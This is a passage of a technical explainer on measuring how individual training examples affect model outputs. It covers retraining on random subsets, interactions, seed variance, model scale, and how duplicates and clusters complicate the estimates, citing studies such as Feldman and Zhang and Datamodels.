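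Shared seeds make the most difference when two runs are otherwise identical. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) tested this kind of pair in language-model pretraining. At step 200 of 9,536, it inserted a 194-token passage into one of the batch's 256 rows, then compared the run with a twin that had the same seed. The two runs were bitwise identical until the insertion and deterministic afterwards. It ran eight such pairs, each with a different seed. The comparison contains no noise from other examples, but each pair measures the effect of only one passage, at one point in training and for one seed. That seed may not be typical, since *f-INE* warns that an example can appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next.

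### Feldman and Zhang's experiments

Feldman and Zhang ran the founding experiment on random subsets to test a theory about why neural networks memorize. According to the theory, natural data have a long tail of rare subtypes, many with only one training image. A network must memorize that one image to classify new images of the subtype correctly. It cannot distinguish such images from mislabelled ones, so it memorizes both. If the theory is right, the correct classification of many test images should depend on a single memorized training image.

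Feldman and Zhang used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, which kept the training set fairly close to the full set while leaving each image out often enough to compare models trained with and without it. They defined the memorization of a training image as the share of models trained on it that classify it correctly, minus the same share among models not trained on it. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, but computed for correct classification of the test image. Both are differences in means, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

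They then selected pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had an estimated memorization of at least 0.25 and an estimated influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Models | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
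| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

Few of these pairs are likely to be pure noise. An outcome of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error for 2,000 models is at most 0.5/√(2,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.024, and the influence threshold of 0.15 is about six times that. The more likely mistake is selecting a pair whose true influence is slightly below the threshold. To see how often this happened, Feldman and Zhang repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 models. They got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each selection also appeared in the other. The last column of the table also depends on the threshold, since a test image with one influence of 0.2 and five of 0.1 counts as depending on a single training image.

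To check the influences together, they removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained on the rest. Over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. They removed at most 1,015 images, or 2% of the training set, whereas removing a random 30% had lowered accuracy by about 3.8 points. This is good evidence that the method found training images that matter for the test images it paired them with. It is also evidence about the full training set, while the estimates describe models trained on 70% of it.

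The memorized images were useful as a group in ImageNet as well. About 32% of the training images had a memorization estimate of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Over 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these showed similar-looking subjects from different series.

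The experiment took a lot of computation. Training one CIFAR-100 model took about four hours on one graphics processor, and training one ImageNet model took about 50 hours on eight. Feldman and Zhang therefore tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained the network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 images with a memorization of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full training. They concluded that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. Like fine-tuning from the full model, the shortcut also changed the treatment, because the earlier layers had already trained on every image.

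### Language models retrained on random subsets

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same estimators to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each with about 112 million parameters, on random 25% subsets of the documents. The target output was the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted correctly from the preceding text. Because standard software reads such large collections in sequence, they approximated random subsets with a hash function, which turns each document into a seemingly random number, and used that number to decide whether to keep the document.

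The counterfactual memorization of a document is how much training on it changes the model's accuracy on it, on average. In the news collection, unusual text such as passages in capital letters, tables and mixed languages had the highest scores, up to about 0.65. Reports of specific events scored in the middle, including one at 0.28. Near-identical stock-option notices scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one of them still trains on others like it.

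Zhang and colleagues checked whether 400 models were enough by ranking the documents with separate groups of models. With 96 models per group, the rankings already agreed closely. This suggests that 400 models are enough to measure memorization, but a document's effect on other texts is usually smaller and harder to measure. The largest of these effects were on nearly identical documents, including one of 0.38 on a copy whose web address began with "http" instead of "https". Pairs with smaller effects were different reports of the same event, and below 0.02 the researchers could see no relationship between the documents.

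The size of these scores depends on the training procedure. The models trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, whereas large language models often make only one pass. The researchers also estimated influences on articles written by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the whole news collection. Since they made these estimates using their own smaller models, the results suggest possible sources for Grover's text but don't measure the documents' effect on Grover.

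More recent experiments have used larger models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on random subsets of 1,500 question-and-answer records. They included each record independently with probability 0.5 and estimated the effect of every record on every other, 2.25 million effects in all. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment randomized only the added records. The original pretraining text has no overlap because it went into every copy.

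In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 4,000 models from scratch, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million web documents. They did this to test membership inference attacks, but their runs have the same design as an attribution experiment and could in principle be used to estimate the effect of any document in the pool on any target. Other researchers retrain on chosen splits instead of random ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, to check whether the examples that influence functions select are relevant to the output.

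The standard-error formula lets us compare the random-subset experiments on one scale. The last column of the table below gives the smallest effect, as a multiple of σ, that each experiment could detect with 80% power in a single test at the 5% level.

| Experiment | Pool of examples | Share included | Runs | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Datamodels*, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50% | 300,000 | 0.01σ |
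| Feldman and Zhang, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 70% | 4,000 | 0.10σ |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1,500 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.18σ |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.1 million | 25% | 400 | 0.32σ |
| Hayes and colleagues | up to 100 million | 50% | 128 per setting | 0.49σ |

σ differs between targets, so the column compares designs, not the absolute size of the effects. A small number of runs per setting was enough for Hayes and colleagues because an attack's success rate is an average over many documents, and doubling the runs from 128 to 256 improved the rate by only 0.2%. But detecting an effect of 0.1σ from a single document would take about 3,100 runs in one setting, roughly three-quarters of the number they trained across all their settings.

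## Finding how an example's effect varies

An average effect can hide large differences. For example, the first lawn picture has an effect of 3.0 without the second picture and 0.2 with it. An example's effect can vary with the other training data, the target, the seed, the time of training and the size of the model.

### Across targets

Variation across targets is the easiest kind to measure, because it takes no new training runs. Suppose a mislabelled fox picture raises the margin for the correct label by 0.3 on each of 1,000 test photographs of reddish dogs and lowers it by 3 on each of 100 foxes. Its average effect on the 1,100 photographs is zero, although it changes the margin on every one. An analyst who expects such differences should estimate the effect separately for each group of targets, and choose the groups before seeing the estimates.

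### With the other training data

The interaction of two examples z and z′, given the rest of the training set R, is

f(R with both) − f(R with z only) − f(R with z′ only) + f(R with neither).

This interaction is the effect of z when z′ is present minus its effect when z′ is absent. For the duplicates a and a′ in the three-example set, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, whether or not b is included. It is negative because either copy has an effect of 1 without the other but no effect when the other is present.

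Statisticians have studied interactions mostly in factorial experiments. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, reanalyse one in which Ugandan voters chose between invented presidential candidates with randomly assigned ethnicities, records, platforms and degrees. Interactions are usually measured from a baseline, and they show that the choice of baseline can change which of two interactions looks larger. This is a problem for a factor like the candidate's record, which had seven levels and no natural baseline. For a training example that is either included or left out, changing the baseline can only reverse the interaction's sign. But if the treatment has three versions, such as no photograph, the photograph with the wrong label and the photograph with the right one, the choice of baseline can again change which interaction looks larger.

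Egami and Imai propose the average marginal interaction effect, which is the effect of a combination minus the average effects of its parts. For both copies compared with neither, it is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.5 this is zero even though the copies are completely redundant, because their average effects of 0.5 each add up to the correct total of 1. The marginal interaction isn't zero for every comparison, since it is 0.5 for one copy compared with neither. At p = 0.9 the average effects of the two copies add up to only 0.2, and the marginal interaction for both compared with neither is 0.8. The marginal interaction therefore gives the error from adding up average effects, and the usual interaction is the better measure of redundancy.

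Egami and Imai also warn that averaged quantities may be of little use for choosing the best combination of treatments. To learn what removing 20 particular photographs would do, a developer should estimate the effect of removing those 20.

### Expanding the output over subsets

The interaction between two examples can depend on a third. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) works through the case of three two-level factors, which has seven effects: three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. With n examples, there are 2^n − 1 effects.

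Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, write the target output as a sum of such terms. They average the output over seeds, so that it depends only on the training set. At p = 0.5, let xᵢ be +1 if the training set includes example i and −1 if it doesn't. Then

f = c + Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + (terms for three or more examples).

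Over random training sets, each product of x's averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every other product. The first-order coefficients are therefore the average effects, up to a constant:

1. Multiply f by xᵢ and average over training sets. Every term except cᵢxᵢ averages to zero, and xᵢ² = 1, so cᵢ = E[f xᵢ].
2. Since xᵢ is +1 in half of the training sets and −1 in the other half, cᵢ is half the mean output with example i minus half the mean output without it.
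3. The average effect of i is therefore 2cᵢ. (At other inclusion probabilities the terms need rescaling, and the factor is 1/√(p(1 − p)).)

Because the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of f across training sets is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except c. The first-order terms account for Σ cᵢ², and the remainder comes from pairs and larger groups. To see what the remainder measures, switch xᵢ from −1 to +1 with everything else fixed. The output changes by

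2(cᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxⱼ + …),

which depends on the other examples unless every higher-order coefficient involving i is zero. The remainder is therefore zero only if each example has the same effect in every training set.

For the three-example set,

f = 1 + 0.25xₐ + 0.25xₐ′ + 0.25x_b − 0.25xₐxₐ′.

Each average effect is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, as in the earlier table. The variance is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the pair term contributes 0.0625 of it, so a quarter of the variance depends on context.

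The expansion also explains what an analyst estimates by fitting a regression to the runs instead of comparing means. The regression gives each example one coefficient and predicts a run's output by adding a constant to the coefficients of the examples in that run. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors of these predictions. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when examples are included independently with any probability p, the coefficients of the best additive prediction are the average effects, and that prediction's mean squared error is the remainder. At p = 0.5, LASSO with penalty λ instead moves every average effect towards zero by 2λ and sets those smaller than 2λ to zero, so a LASSO coefficient of zero is weak evidence that an example has no effect.

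### Measuring the remainder

Fitting a full regression to find its error would require training a great many models. Saunshi and colleagues avoid this by training on pairs of overlapping training sets. With probability ρ, each example is included in or excluded from the second set as it was in the first; otherwise, a new coin flip decides. In the covariance between the two models' outputs, the variance from first-order terms is multiplied by ρ, the variance from pairs by ρ², the variance from triples by ρ³, and so on. In the three-example set with ρ = 0.2, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.1875 + 0.04 × 0.0625 = 0.04. It would be 0.05 if all the variance were first-order. Measuring the covariance at several values of ρ therefore separates the first-order part from the rest. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of examples, but the method can't identify which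 examples interact.

They applied it to 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with half of them in each training set. They trained 12,000 models for each of three values of ρ, using 10 seeds for each training set. The targets were the margins on 1,000 test images. For almost half of the test images, the estimated remainder was below 10% of the total.

This is weak evidence that context matters little, because the "total" is the average squared output, E[f²], which includes the squared mean as well as the variance. If an image's margin has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, then E[f²] = 26, and the remainder would be only 1/26, or 4%, of the total even if interactions produced all of the variance. Saunshi and colleagues found that the additive fit was best for images the models got confidently right or confidently wrong. Dividing by E[f²] would produce this pattern even if interactions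 had the same share of the variance for every image. The results show that an additive formula often predicts the margin well relative to its size, but not how much of an example's effect depends on context.

Whether an example's effect seems to vary also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose each of three photographs adds 2 to the log-odds of "dog", which start at 0. The effects are additive on this scale, but the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998, so each photograph seems to add less than the one before. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may be why additive models work well for margins, which don't level off as probabilities do.

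Individual effects are harder to add up when the output depends on a threshold. Suppose the output is 1 if training includes more than 10 of 20 related photographs, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.9, one photograph makes a difference only when exactly 10 of the other 19 are included, so its average effect is about 0.00003. Ten such effects add up to 0.0003, but leaving out any ten photographs lowers the output from almost 1 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues prove for a function of this kind that the ratio of a group's effect to the sum of its members' individual effects can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

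### Finding which examples interact

The 1.25 billion pairs in a dataset of 50,000 examples don't need separate runs, since the same random subsets sort the runs into four groups for every pair: both examples, either one alone, or neither. But each group is small. The standard error of an estimated interaction is

σ / (p(1 − p)√m),

or 4σ/√m at p = 0.5, which is twice that of an average effect. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.1σ in one pair chosen in advance takes about 12,500 runs, compared with 3,100 for an average effect of the same size. Testing every pair at the 5% level would also produce about 62 million false positives if no pair interacted. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs raises the threshold to 6.6 standard errors and the number of runs to about 89,000, and the analyst still has 1.25 billion numbers to compute for each target.

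The simplest way to reduce the number of pairs to test is to group the photographs in advance. If the developer sorts them by source into 10 groups and includes or omits each group as a whole, there are only 45 pairs of groups. Each group's effect contains all the interactions among its photographs, so the developer can't tell from the experiment which of them were redundant. A developer who already suspects that two photographs interact, such as the lawn pictures, can train on all four combinations of including or omitting each one.

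Another option is to regress the estimated effects on features of the examples, such as the class, the source or the number of similar photographs. If photographs with many near neighbours have smaller effects on average, the slope can be clear even when no individual estimate is, because it combines thousands of noisy estimates. Nobody randomized the features, so the slope describes which photographs have larger effects but doesn't show that adding a near neighbour would reduce a particular photograph's effect. Survey researchers do similar work when they compare effects across groups of respondents, and *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) cautions that low statistical power is a worse problem in such comparisons.

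The analyst can also assume that interactions are sparse (nearly all are zero) and fit a regression that penalizes each interaction it includes. Egami and Imai use such penalties to reduce false discoveries. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* compares methods at different levels of sparsity, noise and available data. This is sensible because a penalized regression can return a short list of interactions even when many weak ones exist. Considering only pairs of examples with large average effects would save computation but miss many duplicates. At p = 0.9, for example, a and a′ each have an average effect of only 0.1, but their interaction is still −1.

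Sometimes the analyst only needs to know whether an example matters at all. The average effect can miss this, because it is zero for an example that raises the output in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) tests whether a factor matters in any way, given the others. Applied to training, such a test would fit a flexible model to the results and measure how much it relies on the example's inclusion, then repeat this many times with that example's coin flips redrawn. If the model relies on the example's inclusion more with the real flips than with nearly all the redrawn ones, the example has some effect, though the test doesn't show in which contexts.

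### Across seeds

An example can also change how much the output varies between seeds. Suppose with one photograph in the training set, the fox's margin for "dog" is +1 in every run. Without it, the margin is −2 in half the runs and +4 in the other half. The mean is +1 in both cases, so the photograph's average effect is zero. But the classifier is wrong in every run with the photograph and in only half the runs without it.

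Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of an example as a difference between two distributions over seeds, that of the output after training on the full data and that of the output after training without the example. The analyst chooses how to measure the difference:

| Measure | Definition | In the fox example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | mean with the example minus mean without it | 0 |
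| Variance increase | variance without the example minus variance with it | 9 |
| Wasserstein influence | smallest root-mean-square change that turns one set of outputs into the other | 3 |

The Wasserstein measure responds to any change in the distribution, but two finite samples have a positive distance even when they come from the same distribution. An analyst should therefore compare the estimate with the distance between two batches of runs on identical data.

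None of these measures gives the effect for a particular seed. If the margin is +1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half, both with and without the photograph, all three measures are zero. Yet removing the photograph could reverse the margin's sign for every seed, a fixed-seed effect of magnitude 2. Detecting this requires pairs of runs that share a seed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues first demonstrated the idea on a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the mean prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain, and this neighbour had the largest Wasserstein influence. On MNIST, they used influence functions to select images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output. Retraining without these images did reduce it, and they were not the same images that had large effects on the mean. In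 a broader comparison, however, influence functions did not predict changes in variance well. Only unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step, did.

They also investigated why leave-one-out effects are so hard to predict. They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients, and removed one example at a time. In single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between the means approached 0.9. Noise between seeds was much larger than the effect of one example, so the low correlation in single runs wasn't evidence that the prediction method had failed. However, measuring an average effect this small would rarely be worth hundreds of retrainings.

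### Over the course of training

Unrolled differentiation also shows how an effect can depend on time. Take a model with one parameter and N training examples. Let r be the estimated change in the parameter from giving a photograph zero weight, g the slope of the loss on that photograph, h the curvature of the total loss and η the learning rate. On average, each training step replaces r with

(1 − ηh)r + ηg/N.

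The first term carries forward the effect of omitting the photograph from earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of omitting it from the current one. If ηh = 0.01, a contribution shrinks to 37% of its size after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. In this simple case, the last uses of a photograph matter most, which is one reason memorization can depend on when a model trained on a passage. A real network has many parameters, and contributions don't fade in directions where the loss is flat.

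If g and h approach constant values, r stops changing at g/(hN), where the amount that fades equals the amount added. This is the influence function for one parameter. With many parameters, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) replaces 1/h.

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function under weaker conditions, apart from a component in the flat directions of the loss. Training has to settle into some local minimum, the learning rate has to decline at a suitable pace, and the example's loss must not slope along the flat directions. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training. Mlodozeniec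 and colleagues also model the trained parameters as random draws that favour low loss. They prove that, as this randomness shrinks, the influence function becomes the best small shift in the parameters for imitating training with the example down-weighted.

On this account, an influence function estimates how one run's final parameters would move within the minimum that run reached, and different runs can reach different minima. Applying it to many runs gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would produce. The approximation applies to small changes in an example's weight and to long training, so it is less reliable for large groups of examples or for runs that stop early.

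### Across model scale

Developers often measure effects in small models because large ones are too expensive to retrain. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether results from small models hold for larger ones. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on 10 different training distributions, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data-selection methods. For each of six test sets, they correlated the small models' losses with the largest models' losses across the training distributions.

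The losses of the 57-million-parameter models were generally highly correlated with those of the largest model, although training them took 175 times less computation. The losses of the 40-million-parameter models, which took 370 times less, tracked the largest model's less closely on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Some small models did no better than random guessing on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, but their losses still tracked the largest model's, so low accuracy does not explain the weaker correlation. Agreement on individual test items was weaker for SQuAD than for HellaSwag.

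These effects come from replacing an entire training distribution and are far larger than those of one document. With only 10 distributions, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. A high correlation means the changes are proportional, so an effect could still be several times larger in one model than in the other. Khaddaj and colleagues also trained larger models on more text, so size was not the only difference between the models.

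They tested the effects of individual examples only in image classifiers. They estimated these effects in networks of different widths using TRAK, a gradient-based method, and added them up to predict the largest network's outputs after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation with the true outputs was 0.21 when the estimates came from the largest network itself and 0.19 or more when they came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply only when the estimates came from networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

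Small networks were therefore nearly as useful as the large one, but the scores are low for both. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to weak estimation methods and randomness in training, and note that better estimators might behave differently across scales. When the score is only 0.21, the networks could disagree about many individual effects without lowering it much. For language models, the researchers instead tested a practical use. They used smaller models to help choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model, and found that the benefit began to decline once the smaller model took a quarter of the computation to train. A developer who uses a small model to find a few important candidates should check them by retraining at the larger scale, even if only with groups of examples.

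### Re-estimating the largest effects

Searching for variation means comparing many estimates, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Suppose a developer estimates the effects of 50,000 photographs from 4,000 runs with σ = 1 and p = 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.032. Even if no photograph has any effect, the largest estimate will average about 0.13. Each estimate is unbiased for a photograph chosen in advance, but the developer chose this one because its estimate was high, so the estimate is likely to contain a large positive error.

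The same thing happens when the effects are real. If the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², and the estimates have normal errors with variance s², the expected true effect of a photograph with estimate e is

e × τ²/(τ² + s²).

With τ = 0.01 and s = 0.032, this is about 9% of e, so a photograph with an estimated effect of 0.13 has an expected true effect of 0.012. Real effects probably have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so the very largest estimates would shrink less.

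The developer can avoid this by choosing the photographs with one set of runs and estimating their effects with fresh runs that use new coin flips and new seeds. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the estimates are unbiased however the developer selected the photographs. Splitting the stored runs in half also works, but it makes each standard error about 40% larger. The same precaution applies when the developer selects the strongest interaction, the most affected target or the example with the largest influence on variance and estimates its size. Feldman and Zhang, for example, could get unbiased estimates of their effects by selecting pairs with one of their two sets of CIFAR-100 models and measuring them with the other.

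## Handling duplicates, clusters and correlated data

Large training sets contain many similar examples, such as copies of a news article, pages built from one template, or photographs taken seconds apart. Similar examples confound one another only if they tend to enter training runs together. If the experimenter flips a separate coin to decide whether to include each example, copies can make one another's effects small, but the estimates of those effects remain unbiased.

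### Copies with separate coins

Suppose the animal photographs include five near-identical pictures of one fox, and any one of them is enough to raise the target output by 1. If each picture is included independently with probability p, the first picture only makes a difference in runs that contain none of the others, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁴. Its average effect is therefore 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.66 at p = 0.1. Removing all five pictures from the full training set would lower the output by 1, so the content is important even though each picture scores low at p = 0.5.

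*Datamodels* shows this pattern for a CIFAR-10 test image with several near-duplicates in the training set. The near-duplicates had the largest estimated effects when the models trained on random 10% subsets, but not when they trained on random halves.

Near-duplicates are common in CIFAR-10. For each test image, *Datamodels* took the ten training images with the largest estimated effects and asked nine crowd workers which ones came from the same scene as the test image. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers picked the same training image. The true share could be higher, because a training image with many near-duplicates might have too small an effect to reach the top ten.

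### Examples that enter together

Developers often add or drop a whole website, contributor or web crawl, so its documents enter or leave the training set together. Suppose example a adds 1 to the output and example b adds 0.5, with no interaction. Each is in half of the training runs, but b is in 90% of the runs that include a and only 10% of those that don't.

| Run contains | Share of runs | Output |
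|---|---|---|
| a and b | 45% | 1.5 |
| only a | 5% | 1.0 |
| only b | 5% | 0.5 |
| neither | 45% | 0 |

The runs with b have a mean output of (0.45 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1.4, and the runs without b have a mean of (0.05 × 1.0)/0.5 = 0.1. The raw comparison gives b an estimated effect of 1.3. This is 0.8 too high because a is present in 90% of the runs with b but only 10% of the runs without it, and the effect of a multiplied by that difference is 0.8. The same comparison gives a an estimated effect of 1.4, so the two estimates add up to 2.7, although the pair adds only 1.5. More runs of this kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

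The analyst can remove the bias by adjusting for a, which means comparing runs with and without b separately among the runs with a and the runs without it. The difference is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 with a and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 without it. This recovers the correct effect, but because the groups are uneven, it needs 2.8 times as many runs as independent coins would for the same precision. It also requires a record of everything that tends to enter with b. If b's website supplies a hundred other documents and the analyst adjusts for only one, b's estimated effect will still include the effects of the rest.

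If a and b are always included or left out together, only the first and last rows of the table remain. These runs show that the pair adds 1.5, but that total is consistent with individual effects of 1 and 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, or 2 and −0.5. Overlap fails because no run includes one example without the other, so only the joint effect is identifiable.

Regression software may still report a separate effect for each example, but the data don't show how to split the total of 1.5 between them. Some programs choose the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which gives 0.75 each. LASSO penalizes the sum of the absolute effects, so its penalty is the same for every split of 1.5 into two positive numbers.

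Redundancy and confounding can also occur together, and here they push the estimate in opposite directions. The next table compares b with one of two duplicates, either of which is enough to raise the output by 1. "Mostly together" means the 90% and 10% pattern above.

| How the two examples enter | Estimate for b | Estimate for one duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| independently, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
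| mostly together, raw comparison | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| mostly together, runs with the other example | 0.5 | 0 |
| mostly together, runs without the other example | 0.5 | 1 |
| always together | joint effect of 1.5 only | joint effect of 1 only |

The raw estimate of 0.9 makes each duplicate look almost indispensable, although removing either one from the full set would change nothing. Adjusting for the other copy reveals the redundancy, since the difference is 0 when the other copy is present and 1 when it is absent. Both differences are correct, and the analyst has to decide how to weight them. Equal weights give 0.5, the average effect at p = 0.5.

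### Dividing credit within one finished model

With only the finished fox classifier, we have one assignment and one margin for the new photograph. Both lawn pictures were in the training set, so we have no comparison that could show what either one did. The margin would be +1.2 whether the first picture caused the error, the second did, or the classifier would have made it anyway.

Retraining can reveal these effects, but even a complete set of potential outcomes does not determine how to divide credit between exact duplicates. Once we know that the output is 0 with neither copy and 1 with one or both, there is no further causal fact about the copies to discover. The Shapley axioms, one of which requires equal treatment of interchangeable examples, give each copy half the credit. Another rule might give all the credit to the copy published first.

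A gradient-based method that scores examples using one finished model gives exact copies identical scores, because their gradients at the final parameters are identical. If the approximation is accurate, each score estimates the effect of slightly reducing that copy's weight, which need not be half the joint effect of two copies. Text similarity also gives exact copies equal scores, but it gives paraphrases different scores because their wording differs, regardless of what the model learned from them.

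### When there are simply too few runs

If the developer randomly and independently includes or excludes each of 50,000 photographs but trains only 10,000 models, many different sets of effects will fit the outputs exactly. Training more models would eventually separate these effects, but it wouldn't separate the effects of examples that are always included together.

Assuming that effects are sparse can also reduce the number of runs needed. Lin and colleagues prove that if only k of N examples have a nonzero average effect, this number grows in proportion to k log N. With about 12,500 runs in a poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, they found an average of 54% of the 50 poisoned images, and 97% of the images they flagged were poisoned.

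A sparsity assumption cannot be used to separate the effects of examples that are always included together, because their inclusion records are identical. The assumption is also less plausible for a training set full of copies, where a large joint effect may consist of many tiny individual effects.

### Randomizing whole clusters

A developer who knows which photographs belong together can flip one coin per cluster to decide whether to include the whole cluster. Suppose a cluster has ten copies of a photograph, including one or more of them adds 1 to the output, and σ = 1. If each copy gets its own coin at p = 0.5, its average effect is 1/512, and detecting that effect with 80% probability would take about 8.2 million runs. With one coin for all ten, the effect is 1 and about 30 runs are enough.

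Lin and colleagues treated each contributor's images as a cluster in a test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The roughly 252,000 images came from 3,578 people, and they corrupted the labels on ten people's images. With about 1,900 runs, they detected 79% of the contributors with corrupted labels and flagged no others.

Cluster effects don't show which members of a cluster matter. Duplicates also have to be in the same cluster. If two websites publish the same agency report and each website is randomly included or excluded on its own, the model can still learn the report from one when the other is left out, so both websites may seem to have little effect. Larger clusters reduce this risk but make the answer less specific.

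### Randomizing clusters and then members

Lin and colleagues also describe a design that measures the effects of both clusters and their individual members. They include each cluster with probability p₁, then include each member of the included clusters with probability p₂.

Ignoring the clusters would bias the estimates for their members. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, another member of the same cluster is in half of the runs that contain a given member, but in only one-sixth of the runs that don't. The fair comparison uses only the runs that include the cluster, where each member is included independently of the others. Lin and colleagues build this comparison into a two-level regression. Since only half of the runs include the cluster, estimating a member's effect takes twice as many runs as it would if the cluster were always present.

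One test of the design divided 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups of 1,000 by time. Two groups contained poisoned sources, 5 in one and 10 in the other. After 1,500 runs, the two-level method had found about 60% of the poisoned sources within the groups, with almost no false positives. The method without groups had not yet detected any. This is a favourable case for the two-level method, because the poisoned sources were concentrated in two groups. If every group had contained one, the first level would have had far more groups to find.

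### Removing duplicates before training

Removing all but one copy of each example makes the remaining copy's effect easier to measure, but it changes the training set and therefore the estimand. If an existing model was trained on a hundred copies of a passage and now reproduces it, an experiment on deduplicated data may give the wrong explanation, because the number of copies was part of the cause.

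In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) tested how repeated content affects a language model. They chose 1,000 random questions from the 14,042 in the test set of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data containing up to three paraphrases of each chosen question, with or without an exact copy. Accuracy on these leaked questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and adding the exact copy raised it further. Because the questions were chosen at random, the difference in accuracy between leaked and other questions is good evidence that leaking them affected accuracy. Since the paraphrases raised accuracy too, deleting only the exact copies would have left part of the effect in place.

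Finding every duplicate is difficult. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), text collections still contain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and redundant web pages after aggressive deduplication. *Datamodels* gives a similar example from FMoW, a collection of satellite images. FMoW's creators had removed duplicates, but about 20% of the test images were still within a quarter of a mile of a training image.

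Whether two documents count as duplicates may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning but different wording produce the same gradients in more capable models. A small model might learn different things from two paraphrases that are redundant for a large one. Deduplication that is thorough enough for a small trial model may therefore leave documents that are redundant for the larger final model.

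### Measuring the effect of a group

The remaining option is to report the effect of removing the whole group. Retraining without the group measures this directly and requires no rule for dividing credit among its members. But there are too many possible groups to retrain without each one, so researchers often add up the members' individual scores instead.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, checked such sums against retraining. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were made up of examples that shared a feature, some were clusters of similar examples, some were made up of examples with high influence, and some were random. The models were logistic regressions, which take little compute to retrain. The rank correlation between the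 summed influences and the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the effects, often by a lot. The range of group sizes may explain part of the correlation, since larger groups usually have both larger summed influences and larger true effects.

Their analysis of identical copies explains the underestimation. Let h be the share of the training loss's curvature, in the relevant direction, that comes from one copy. For a target that is linear in the parameters, the effect of removing k copies is approximately

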